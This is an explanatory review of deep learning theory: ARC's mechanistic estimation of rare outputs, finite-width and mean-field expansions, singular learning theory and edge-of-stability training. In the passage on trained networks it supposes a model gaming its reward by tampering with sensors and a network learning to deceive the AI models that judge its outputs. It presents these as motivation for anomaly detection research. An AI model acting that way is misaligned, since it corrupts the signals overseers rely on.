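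One run of a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, and reaching a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that a version of cumulant propagation that stores the high-order cumulants in compressed form takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster. They proved this only for fairly precise estimates, where ε² is at most of order 1/n² and ε doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. At width 256, sampling needs about 65,000 runs to reach an ε² of 1/n², ignoring constant factors. For looser estimates, they proved only that the basic method matches sampling.

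The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so for practical networks the evidence comes from experiments. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a factor of 1,000, but with eight layers the method began to lose to sampling when K reached 4.

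These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take more time to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware.

Rare events matter more for safety, and sampling estimates their probabilities poorly. When an event's probability is below 1/N, the typical error from N samples is larger than the probability, so guessing zero would be more accurate. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their networks to output 1 if a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the small probability of exceeding 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of roughly two in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, its typical error was under 30 percent of the probability, while the error from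 5,695 samples would be about ten times the probability.

Earlier tests on trained networks were less favourable to this approach. Wu and Hilton estimated how often language models with one to four layers produce particular rare outputs. Searching for inputs that trigger the output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, though both beat plain sampling.

ARC has also found estimators for some problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that are competitive with sampling on problems including random 3-SAT puzzles. The physicists' methods for 3-SAT describe typical puzzles, while ARC's estimate the fraction of all possible assignments that solve a given random puzzle. Like the random networks, these puzzles contain nothing learned, so the estimator doesn't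 have to be given an explanation.

### An open contest

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its algorithm. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked contestants to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks as accurately as possible within a fixed budget of operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

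In the first main phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organizers switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

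jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, gives more detail. It is one contestant's survey of other contestants' reports, written with help from a language model, so its figures are less reliable than the organizers' statement. According to the survey, many strong entries replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. One team's improved form of cumulant propagation cut the error by 77 percent compared with the K = 3 version by Wu and colleagues, but its error was still about eight times that of a leading spaced-input method. Another entry by the same team combined the approaches, using a cumulant calculation to correct a sampled average, which removed about 18 percent of the error.

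The outcome of the first phase is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an advantage only when the width is large enough for the given depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows like (L/n)^K. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8 in the first phase, compared with 1/64 in their four-layer tests and in the second phase. But the outcome counts against ARC's broader expectation, because ARC's principle should hold at any depth and contestants had a strong incentive to find a winning mechanistic method.

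### What "mechanistic" means

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. The rule applies to every component of a network as well as to the whole. An estimator may still choose at random which parts to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest.

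For about six months in 2026, ARC tried to do without a definition. Its researchers conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator that does slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC hoped for estimators whose squared errors, summed in the same way, have a finite total. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property, hoping that they would turn out to be mechanistic.

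On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this doesn't work in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture about idealized random functions, and they verified it in Lean. They therefore consider the main conjecture very likely false. They add that some methods based on spaced inputs have the formal property without being mechanistic, so the property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway.

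They maintain that the counterexample leaves the matching sampling principle intact and is only a small setback for the programme. They also call the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. Critics still have no precise statement to test. If someone found a network on which every known mechanistic method did worse than sampling, ARC could reply that a better explanation exists. The principle can guide research, but it can't yet support a claim about a particular system.

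### Trained networks and other obstacles

None of the results on random networks applies directly to a trained network. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues works because low-order cumulants matter most in a random network. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would discard them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update an explanation after each step of training so that the estimator keeps the high-order terms that matter.

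In 2025 David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published three posts criticizing the programme's work on finding explanations, estimating low probabilities, and detecting when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the objections. ARC has since made more progress on some of these problems than on others.

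Even tiny networks are still difficult to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they seriously worked on has 432, and they failed to understand it fully. A large language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Studying the weights alone may also not be enough to find hidden failures. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from running it. If training produced weights like that, no analysis of the finished network could reveal a hidden failure. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A second version of the matching sampling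 principle states that a suitable explanation can always be built up this way, in no more than about the time that training takes. If so, training and explaining the network would together take roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

This is a reasonable answer to obfuscation, but it limits who could use the method. A company could use it to monitor its own training runs, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not use it. The estimator also doesn't have to verify the explanation. ARC argues this is acceptable because the principle already requires accuracy on average over the randomness of training, but an auditor would have to trust whoever produced the explanation.

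For estimating low probabilities, ARC can cite the results for random networks, but those assume Gaussian inputs. Nobody can write down the distribution of requests to a chatbot, so ARC would have to learn it from examples, which seems to reintroduce the kind of inference it wants to avoid. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* replies that training has optimized the network to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized the outside world in that way, so it is safe to learn about the world from samples as long as the analysis of the network itself is mechanistic. This argument is persuasive for ordinary requests but weaker for attacks, because attackers choose their inputs to cause failures.

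Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires a definition of catastrophe. *Competing with sampling* suggests having other AI models judge each output, but acknowledges that a network more capable than its judges could learn to deceive them. ARC hopes to deal with this through mechanistic anomaly detection, the subject of Matolcsi's remaining post. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever sensors show that a building is secure. It could get the same readings by securing the building or by tampering with the sensors. If an explanation of why the sensors normally show a secure building covered only the first method, a detector could flag any case where they showed one for a different reason.

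Nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone at ARC can. Many at ARC remain optimistic but have mostly set the problem aside while they work out how to explain why a network succeeds at all.

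## When the error of an approximation is known

ARC's heuristic estimators come without an error bound, and so do most of the physicists' calculations. Some of these calculations are still much more trustworthy than others, because theorists know roughly how wrong they are. A controlled approximation has to pass three tests:

1. It has a named small parameter, such as one over the width, and becomes exact as that parameter goes to zero.
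2. Theorists can calculate the next term, which gives an estimate of the error.
3. The error shrinks at the predicted rate when someone varies the parameter.

The last test is whether the error shrinks at the predicted rate as the width n grows, since an approximation can agree with a single experiment by accident. If the first neglected term is proportional to 1/n², doubling the width should cut the error to a quarter, which is unlikely to happen by coincidence.

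### The finite-width expansion

The main controlled calculation in deep learning is the expansion that Roberts and Yaida developed with Boris Hanin. They write the distribution of a trained network's outputs as its infinite-width form plus corrections proportional to 1/n, 1/n² and so on, where n is the width, and they calculate the first correction. At infinite width, the calculation involves only the output and its gradient with respect to the weights, and training is lazy, meaning that the features don't change. The first correction also involves second and third derivatives. With it included, the features change during training and the result depends on the training algorithm, as in real networks.

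A deep linear network with random weights shows how large such corrections are. Suppose every layer has n neurons and every weight is Gaussian with variance 1/n. Let S be the average square of the signal in a layer, relative to the input.

1. Each layer multiplies S by a random factor, because a finite set of random weights never has exactly its average effect. The factor has mean 1 and variance 2/n.
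2. The average square of the factor is therefore 1 + 2/n.
3. The factors are independent, so after L layers the average of S is still 1, but the average of S² is (1 + 2/n)^L.

The variance of S is therefore (1 + 2/n)^L − 1. It is zero at infinite width, and the leading correction is 2L/n. Every layer adds a fluctuation, so the small parameter is L/n rather than 1/n.

| Variance of S | Depth 10, width 1,000 | Depth 100, width 100 |
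|---|---|---|
| L/n | 0.01 | 1 |
| Leading correction, 2L/n | 0.0200 | 2.00 |
| With the next term | 0.0202 | 3.98 |
| Depth and width growing together, e^(2L/n) − 1 | 0.0202 | 6.39 |
| Exact | 0.0202 | 6.24 |

For the 10-layer network, the leading correction is within 1 percent of the exact variance. Doubling the width cuts the remaining error from 0.00018 to 0.000045, a factor of four, as predicted. For the 100-layer network, the leading correction misses two-thirds of the variance, and the next term is almost as large as the first. Doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of six instead of four, another sign that many neglected terms still matter. A 100-layer network would need a width of about 10,000 for the approximation to be as well controlled as it is for the 10-layer one.

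The same numbers matter to engineers. S typically varies between random starts by 14 percent of its average in the 10-layer network and by 250 percent in the 100-layer one. In *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Yaida calls networks with a small but nonzero L/n "effectively deep" and those with a large L/n "overly deep". Roberts and Yaida find it fortunate that the theory is most accurate for effectively deep networks, because these also work best in practice.

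The checks above concern random networks. For trained networks, Roberts and Yaida give a formula for the 1/n correction, but their book omits the experiments that would test it. The number of training examples may also compete with width, as depth does. In *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, Ringel (2025) notes that a trained network approaches the infinite-width Gaussian limit only if its width far exceeds the number of training examples, and calls this condition very unrealistic. By that condition, a width of 1,000 is far too small for 60,000 training images.

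### When depth and width grow together

The phrase "an infinitely large network" is ambiguous because the result can depend on whether width or depth grows first. If the width goes to infinity first, S equals 1 in every network, however deep. If the depth goes to infinity first at a fixed width, S shrinks towards zero in nearly every network, but its average stays at 1 because increasingly rare networks have enormous signals.

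Theorists can also let L and n both grow with L/n fixed. The variance of S then approaches e^(2L/n) − 1, which is within 3 percent of the exact value even for the 100-layer network.

*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the logarithm of the signal's size becomes Gaussian in this joint limit, where depth and width grow together, and gives explicit error bounds. In the linear example, nine out of ten 10-layer networks should have S between about 0.78 and 1.25. For the 100-layer networks, the range is about 0.04 to 3.8.

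*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes joint limits in general as largely open, although for a single input and activation functions like ReLU, the limiting distribution is known to depend on L/n. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) points out that in a later expansion by Hanin, terms that look as small as a power of 1/n can also contain powers of the depth. Counting only powers of 1/n may therefore make a calculation seem more accurate than it is.

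Residual networks can avoid the problem if each layer's correction to the running total is divided by √L. Each layer then adds a fluctuation of order 1/(Ln), so L layers together add only about 1/n. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) shows that the order of the limits doesn't matter under this scaling. A residual design alone is not enough, however. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) studies residual networks whose depth and width grow in a fixed ratio, and finds that the variance of the output is exponentially larger than the infinite-width limit predicts. Its formulas depend on an unproved conjecture, but they agreed with simulations of finite networks.

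### Mean-field theory of rich training

In Roberts and Yaida's theory, feature learning appears as a finite-width correction. Mean-field theory scales the network's output by 1/n, where n is the width, which allows feature learning at infinite width. The theory describes the population of neurons instead of following each one.

A two-layer linear network with a single input, equal to 1, shows how this works. Its output is

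f = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ) / n

where all the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Let y be the correct output and B the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over the neurons. If the steps are very small and the learning rate is proportional to n, gradient descent gives

df/dt = (y − f)B

dB/dt = 4(y − f)f

The equations now involve only two numbers, f and B, instead of the 2n separate weights. B is also the network's tangent kernel, which would stay constant in lazy training. At infinite width, f starts at 0 and B at 2, and B² − 4f² stays equal to 4 throughout training. With y = 1, B therefore rises from 2 to 2.83 by the end of training.

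A finite network obeys the same two equations but starts from slightly different random values. Its final kernel typically differs from the infinite-width value by about 5 percent at width 100 and 0.5 percent at width 10,000. The error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the width, so the approximation is controlled.

Nonlinear networks require more than two numbers. Dynamical mean-field theory tracks the correlation between a layer's responses to any two training examples at any two moments in training. These correlations determine how a typical neuron changes, and averaging over typical neurons must reproduce the same correlations, so theorists solve for both together. The theory assumes wide layers and random starting weights, and predicts how the features and the loss develop. Simon and colleagues credit Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan with describing how the features of deep networks change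 in this wide-layer limit, and cite their later work on corrections for finite width.

Mean-field theory therefore has a small parameter and a next term, but it is hard to use. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) write in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* that theories of rich training often consist of many nonlinear equations that take heavy computation to solve. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* guesses that mean-field theory is still a more relevant description of real networks than the expansion of Roberts and Yaida. The commenter admires their book but had not studied mean-field theory closely enough to compare the two.

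### Closures and scaling arguments

Many calculations in field theory use a closure, which reduces the equations to a manageable set by replacing a fluctuating quantity with its average or treating it as Gaussian. Closures range from controlled to uncontrolled.

Ringel starts with very wide networks after long training with random noise of strength T added to the updates. Such a network learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength λ in the network's kernel and there are m training examples, then

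fraction learned = λ / (λ + T/m)

For example, with T = 1 and λ = 0.01, the network learns half the pattern from 100 examples and 90 percent of it from 900. The formula is the first term of an expansion that works when the noise is much larger than the network's squared errors.

The expansion fails when noise is low, because the neglected terms become large. Physicists then replace T with T plus the network's average squared error, which they have to solve for at the same time. No small parameter controls the error of this approximation when noise is low, and Ringel lists how to go beyond it as an open question. Such calculations also average over possible training sets, often with the replica method, which lacks a general proof.

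Another closure, for feature learning, assumes that the weights into the hidden layer stay Gaussian but lets training change their spread in different directions. Ringel compares its predictions with a three-layer convolutional network that learns from a teacher and with a five-layer one trained on CIFAR-10. But the assumption can fail abruptly. In a two-layer network of width 1,000, adding a small cubic term to the target instead of subtracting it brings the network close to a phase transition. Past such a transition, some neurons specialize in one feature, and a single Gaussian no longer describes the weights.

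Rubin and colleagues give up some accuracy deliberately in exchange for simplicity. They call their method a "heuristic route", and it predicts only how quantities scale, such as whether the number of training examples a network needs grows as d or as d³, where d is the number of inputs. They separate the argument into bounds, approximations and heuristics:

1. They derive a lower bound on the number of examples. It depends on how unlikely a random network is to resemble the target by chance.
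2. They can't usually calculate that probability, so they approximate it with simpler distributions and choose the one with the lowest "energy", which is proportional to the number of examples.
3. They take the candidates from a short list of patterns known from earlier work. A layer may stay lazy, amplify one feature, or have some of its neurons specialize in one feature.

Take a network with two hidden layers and a target that is a cubic function of one direction in the input. If both layers stay lazy, the energy grows as d³. If M neurons in the second layer, of width n₂, specialize in that direction, the energy is roughly

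M × d + n₂ / M

The first term is the energy required for M neurons to specialize, and the second falls as M grows. The total is lowest at M = √(n₂/d). With d = 100 and n₂ = 10,000, that gives 10 neurons and an energy of 2,000, compared with a million for the lazy pattern. The estimate omits constants, so only the large difference is meaningful, and it implies that the network will learn features.

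The predicted scaling agreed well with experiments. When Rubin and colleagues divided the number of training examples by the predicted scale, learning curves for networks of different sizes fell onto a single curve, both for the three-layer networks and for small attention layers with 8 or 16 inputs per position. In two-layer networks, the number of specialized neurons grew with √(n/d) as predicted, from about two to seven.

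Theory and experiment agreed less closely on the actual numbers. For the two-layer networks, the number of examples needed was proportional to d in both, but the slope was about 42 examples per input in one and about 24 in the other. An engineer could conclude that doubling d doubles the data required, but could not tell whether 1,500 examples are enough when d is 50.

These experiments test the predicted exponents but don't give an error estimate for untested cases. If the list omits a lower-energy pattern that the network can use, the predicted exponent may be wrong. Rubin and colleagues also state that their lower bound can become vacuous when the network overfits, and that they have not yet extended the method to training dynamics.

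### Are real networks discretized infinite ones?

The Discretization Hypothesis would extend something like control of the approximation error to deep learning as a whole. Simon and colleagues compare a finite network to a numerical solution of a differential equation, such as a weather model on a grid. A finer grid takes more computation but gives an answer closer to the continuous solution. Width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid, and perhaps so would the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of data. On this view, finite size typically makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory and computation.

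Roberts and Yaida's networks learn features only at finite width, but this refutes one choice of limit rather than the hypothesis, because networks also learn features in the mean-field limit. The hypothesis is hard to refute while nobody has specified the limit, since a defender can suggest that some other limit would provide any apparent benefit of finite size.

A theory of the scaling laws that researchers observe across model sizes probably needs a limit in which data and network size grow together. Simon and colleagues note that infinitely large networks trained on a fixed amount of data can fit that data perfectly, and so don't reproduce these laws.

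The learning rate is a harder case because large steps tend to steer training towards flatter parts of the loss, and this effect disappears as the steps become infinitely small. Theorists have proposed smooth, time-averaged flows that include the effect, and their predictions closely match experiments. If such a flow reproduced everything useful about large steps, it would support the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis is uncontrolled, because it involves several small parameters but doesn't specify the limit or how fast real networks approach it.

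### Singular learning theory at realistic data sizes

Singular learning theory has a clear small parameter, 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The dispute is over whether m is large enough in practice.

The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which gives each region of weight space a share of belief according to its volume and how well it fits the data. Classical statistics assumes that the loss around the best weights is shaped like a bowl. A model then pays a penalty of half its number of weights times log m. In neural networks, however, many different weights compute the same function, so the bottom of the loss is not a simple bowl. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good*, argue that the classical approximation is therefore inappropriate. Singular learning theory replaces half the number of weights with a learning coefficient λ, which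 can be much smaller:

penalty ≈ λ log m

For example, suppose two weights u and v lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is u²v², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. With m examples, the belief assigned to good fits is an integral whose leading term is proportional to log m/√m, by a formula that Lin discusses. For an ordinary two-dimensional bowl it would be proportional to 1/m. The leading term approaches the exact integral slowly, accounting for 78 percent of it at a thousand examples and 88 percent at a million. Reaching 99 percent would take about 10⁸⁴ examples. This does little harm here because the theory uses the logarithm of the integral, where the error at a million examples is only 0.13.

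Singular learning theory works at finite data sizes in some simple models. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* uses linear models whose exact answer is known. It proves, and confirms numerically, that the classical penalty is too large by a multiple of log m, where m is the number of examples. In one of these models, regression with a matrix of rank r, the learning coefficient is r/2. With 100 weights, a rank of 10 and a thousand examples, the classical penalty would be 345, compared with 35 in singular learning theory.

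Dmitry Vaintrob, a critic of the theory, accepts that it is exact with enough data, but objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that its errors may be exponentially large in the number of weights at realistic data sizes. Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, but one has a learning coefficient lower by 10. At a million examples, the lower coefficient gives that solution an advantage of 138. If the terms that the theory neglects favour the other solution by 300, the theory predicts the wrong one until there are about 10¹³ examples.

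In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of the theory replies that such expansions succeed throughout science and that only experiments can establish where they are valid. The defender also objects to calling the theory one of infinite data, because most of its content concerns the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss. A critic in the same discussion agrees that nobody can rule out the leading terms in principle, but guesses that networks usually start to generalize correctly well before those terms dominate, especially when the networks have far more weights than examples. The critic adds that theorists could also examine this without experiments, by estimating the neglected terms or solving special cases.

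The critic is right that success elsewhere doesn't show that the leading terms dominate in a neural network, but admits that their own claim is a guess. The linear models don't settle the question either. A commenter on *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* agrees that the learning coefficient is much lower for linear networks, so they may be a favourable case.

Both sides also accept that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent, so even a perfectly controlled expansion would need another argument to connect it to training in practice. Vaintrob still values the theory as a source of toy models and, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, credits its practitioners with developing methods for sampling the weights of real networks.

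### What control leaves out

Control describes what happens as a parameter goes to zero, but an engineer has one network with a fixed size. Many expansions in physics are asymptotic. With a fixed number of terms, the error vanishes as the parameter shrinks, but at any fixed value of the parameter, adding terms eventually makes the result worse. A standard example is

1 − ε + 2ε² − 6ε³ + 24ε⁴ − …

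which approximates the integral of e^(−t)/(1 + εt) over all positive t. At ε = 0.1 the exact value is 0.9156, and the first five terms give 0.9164. At ε = 0.5 the exact value is 0.72, but the successive totals are 1, 0.5, 1, 0.25 and 1.75. A theorist who had tested this series only at small ε would have had every reason to trust it.

An approximation with a small average error can also be badly wrong about rare events. For the 10-layer linear network of width 1,000, the leading correction gives the variance of the signal to within 1 percent. But a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance predicts that about one such network in a trillion starts with S above 2, twice the average. The true figure is about one in 4 million, some 250,000 times higher. The joint limit gives an estimate only about a third too high, because it describes the logarithm of the signal, which is close to Gaussian.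 But Roberts and Yaida point out that in any finite network, the joint limit also fails for averages of sufficiently high powers of the signal, which depend on the rarest cases.

A theory that predicts a network's error rate to within 0.1 percentage points could still be completely wrong about one input in a thousand. Yaida's "Principle of Typicality" is to "ask what happens typically", which is the right question when choosing starting weights. But someone looking for a rare catastrophic output needs to know the error in the tail, which can stay large while the average error goes to zero.

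## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Theorems have a different weakness from approximations. They guarantee nothing once an assumption fails. The clearest example in deep learning is gradient descent. A standard lemma shows that every step lowers the loss as long as the loss is not too sharply curved. In practice, the curvature rises during training until this condition fails, yet training still works.

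### The descent lemma

Let G be the length of the gradient, which is the slope of the loss in its steepest direction. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent moves the weights a distance ηG downhill. The sharpness S is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

1. If the slope stayed the same along the whole step, the loss would fall by the slope times the distance, which is ηG².
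2. Curvature can flatten the slope or even reverse it. If the sharpness is at most S everywhere along the step, this adds back at most ½S(ηG)².
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the lemma:

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηS/2)G²

If S is below 2/η, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. If the sharpness never exceeds 50, each step reduces the loss by at least half the amount predicted from the slope alone. Classical proofs that gradient descent converges assume such a limit on the curvature.

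A loss with a single weight x shows what can happen above the limit. If the loss is ½Sx², its gradient is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.02 and x starting at 1:

| Curvature S | Factor per step | Distance from the minimum after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 90 | −0.8 | 0.01 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 38 |

At a curvature of 90, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. At 110, each step overshoots and lands farther away, so the loss grows by 44 percent per step.

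With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. A network's loss is nearly quadratic over short distances, so it seemed that gradient descent could train a network only if the sharpness stayed below 2/η.

### What happens in real training

Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors studied full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from all the training examples. In 2021 they reported that the sharpness instead typically rises to 2/η early in training and then hovers around that value. They called this regime the edge of stability.

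The website *How does gradient descent work?*, by Cohen and Alex Damian, shows a typical run, in which a vision transformer is trained with η = 0.02 to classify small photographs. The sharpness climbs until it passes 100. The weights then swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grow, as they do in the quadratic example, until they push the loss up. Then the sharpness drops below 100, the swings shrink and the loss comes back down. For the rest of the run the sharpness stays near 100, while the loss jumps from step to step but falls in the long run.

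With η = 0.01, the same network's sharpness rises to 200 and hovers there. This value depends on the learning rate, which the engineer chose, so it can't be a fixed property of the network or the photographs. Gradient descent itself must be holding the sharpness there. If the engineer halved the learning rate to satisfy the lemma's condition, the sharpness would just double.

The descent lemma's condition fails for much of the run, so the occasional rises in loss don't contradict it. But the lemma can't explain why training succeeds.

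### Self-stabilization

Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee found an explanation in 2023 by keeping one more term than the quadratic picture does. Suppose the weights are swinging around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from it. The gradient at their actual position is then

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where L is the loss and ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The term xSu causes the swings. It changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two successive steps. But ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of w̄. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term makes every step lower the sharpness a little, by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

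The effect appears in a loss with only two weights, x and y:

loss = ½yx² − 5y

This describes a valley whose floor lies along x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y. The floor slopes down towards larger y, so the valley gets narrower as the weights descend. With η = 0.02, each step changes the weights as follows:

new x = (1 − 0.02y)x

new y = y + 0.02(5 − ½x²)

While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.1 per step. Once y passes 100, the swings in x start to grow. A swing of 1 barely slows y, which still rises by 0.09 per step. But when x reaches 10, y falls by 0.9 per step, and when x reaches 20, it falls by 3.9. Soon y drops back below 100, the swings shrink and y starts rising again.

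Damian and co-authors called this feedback self-stabilization. Gradient descent keeps the curvature low as it goes, so the classical account, in which it converges because the curvature is low, reverses cause and effect. The argument isn't specific to neural networks. They matter only because their sharpness tends to rise during training, as y does in the example. Cohen and co-authors had named this tendency progressive sharpening.

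### The central flow

Self-stabilization explains why the swings don't grow forever, but not where the weights end up. Following every swing is difficult because several directions often reach the limit together. With k such directions, about k² quantities interact, and their motion can be chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore modelled only the average path of the weights, which they call the central flow.

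Cohen's lecture *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (2026) goes through the derivation for a single unstable direction and labels two of its three steps "Not rigorous!":

1. **Not rigorous.** Write the weights as a smooth path w(t) plus a swing x along u, and average the gradient over time. The swings average to zero, so the term xSu disappears. The average of x², written σ², does not, which leaves ∇L + ½σ²∇S.
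2. **Not rigorous.** Suppose that the smooth path follows this average gradient, so that dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S). Experiments show the sharpness hovering at 2/η, so require it to stay exactly there.
3. Use the chain rule to calculate how fast the sharpness changes along the path, and set the result to zero. Only one value of σ² makes this work:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

The averaging step assumes that the swings are much faster than everything else and that u turns slowly. It also drops all higher-order terms of the series and ignores movement in other directions. None of these assumptions comes with an error estimate.

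In the two-weight example, the formula gives σ² = 10, which a simple argument confirms. Over a complete cycle, y returns to roughly where it started, so its rises and falls must cancel, which requires x² to average about 10. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the swings, which helps explain why such a crude method can be accurate.

The central flow goes downhill as gradient descent would with tiny steps, except that it slides along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along this path. The jumps in the measured loss come from the swings, which raise it by σ²/η on average. The learning rate sets both the speed of training and the boundary, so a larger learning rate moves the weights faster but confines them to a flatter region.

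Cohen and colleagues tested whether the flow predicts the size of the swings, the smoothed loss and the path of the weights on six types of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and the newer Mamba design. Agreement on the sharpness is no evidence for the theory, because the flow holds it at 2/η by construction. The flow generally stayed close to the actual weights for the whole run. Gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation that assumes infinitely small steps, moved steadily away from the actual weights once training reached the edge. Even when three directions were unstable at once and the swings looked erratic, the theory predicted their average squared size in each direction.

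Before training reaches the edge of stability, gradient flow also approximates gradient descent accurately, but nobody has explained why. The proven upper bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with training time, far faster than the distance measured in experiments.

Cohen and colleagues also describe where the central flow breaks down:

- It requires third derivatives of the loss and repeated calculation of the sharpest directions, so they could run it only on small networks and datasets.
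- It becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. At very high rates, real training sometimes blows up in the middle of a run, which never happens in the central flow.
- It is usually less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, than for squared error. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.
- It often fails for networks with ReLU, whose kink at zero has no well-defined second or third derivative. When they gradually changed a smooth function into ReLU, the accuracy got worse.

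The theory also covers only full-batch training, whereas engineers nearly always calculate each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The random swings this causes also reduce sharpness, but they begin earlier, and the sharpness then levels off below 2/η, according to Cohen's lecture. It isn't clear that such training swings around a smooth path.

The blow-ups are the most serious of these failures for anyone who wants a guarantee. An engineer would most want to predict them, and the central flow does not. Unlike the descent lemma, the central flow also has no condition that an engineer can check.

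### Berthier's small parameter

The central flow began as an uncontrolled approximation. The learning rate η, though the obvious choice, can't serve as the small parameter. As η goes to zero, 2/η grows without limit, so the sharpness never reaches it and training never enters the edge of stability.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposed a different parameter in September. Suppose that the loss has the form

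f = g + εh

where g is a valley with a flat floor, h is a gentle slope along it, and ε is small. Gradient descent takes the same steps on the loss g/ε + h if the learning rate is εη, so a small ε means that the valley is steep compared with the slope of its floor.

Training then has three timescales. The weights jump from one side of the valley to the other at every step. A cycle of self-stabilization takes roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights take roughly 1/ε steps to move a substantial distance along the valley. If ε is 0.0001, the timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

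Berthier treats the three times as independent variables, a classical technique called the method of multiple scales, and writes the weights as a series in powers of √ε. The method rules out any term that would eventually grow larger than the terms before it. The leading term is the central flow. The next term, smaller by a factor of √ε, contains the swings and the self-stabilization cycle. The expansion also makes the central flow's loosely defined time average precise, since σ² is the average of the squared swing over the self-stabilization cycle.

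In simulations with ε between 0.01 and 0.00001, gradient descent moved closer to the central flow as ε shrank. The theory has a small parameter, a next term and a predicted rate at which the error shrinks. But the method gives only a formal derivation, so Berthier calls the conclusions "results" rather than theorems and describes them as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

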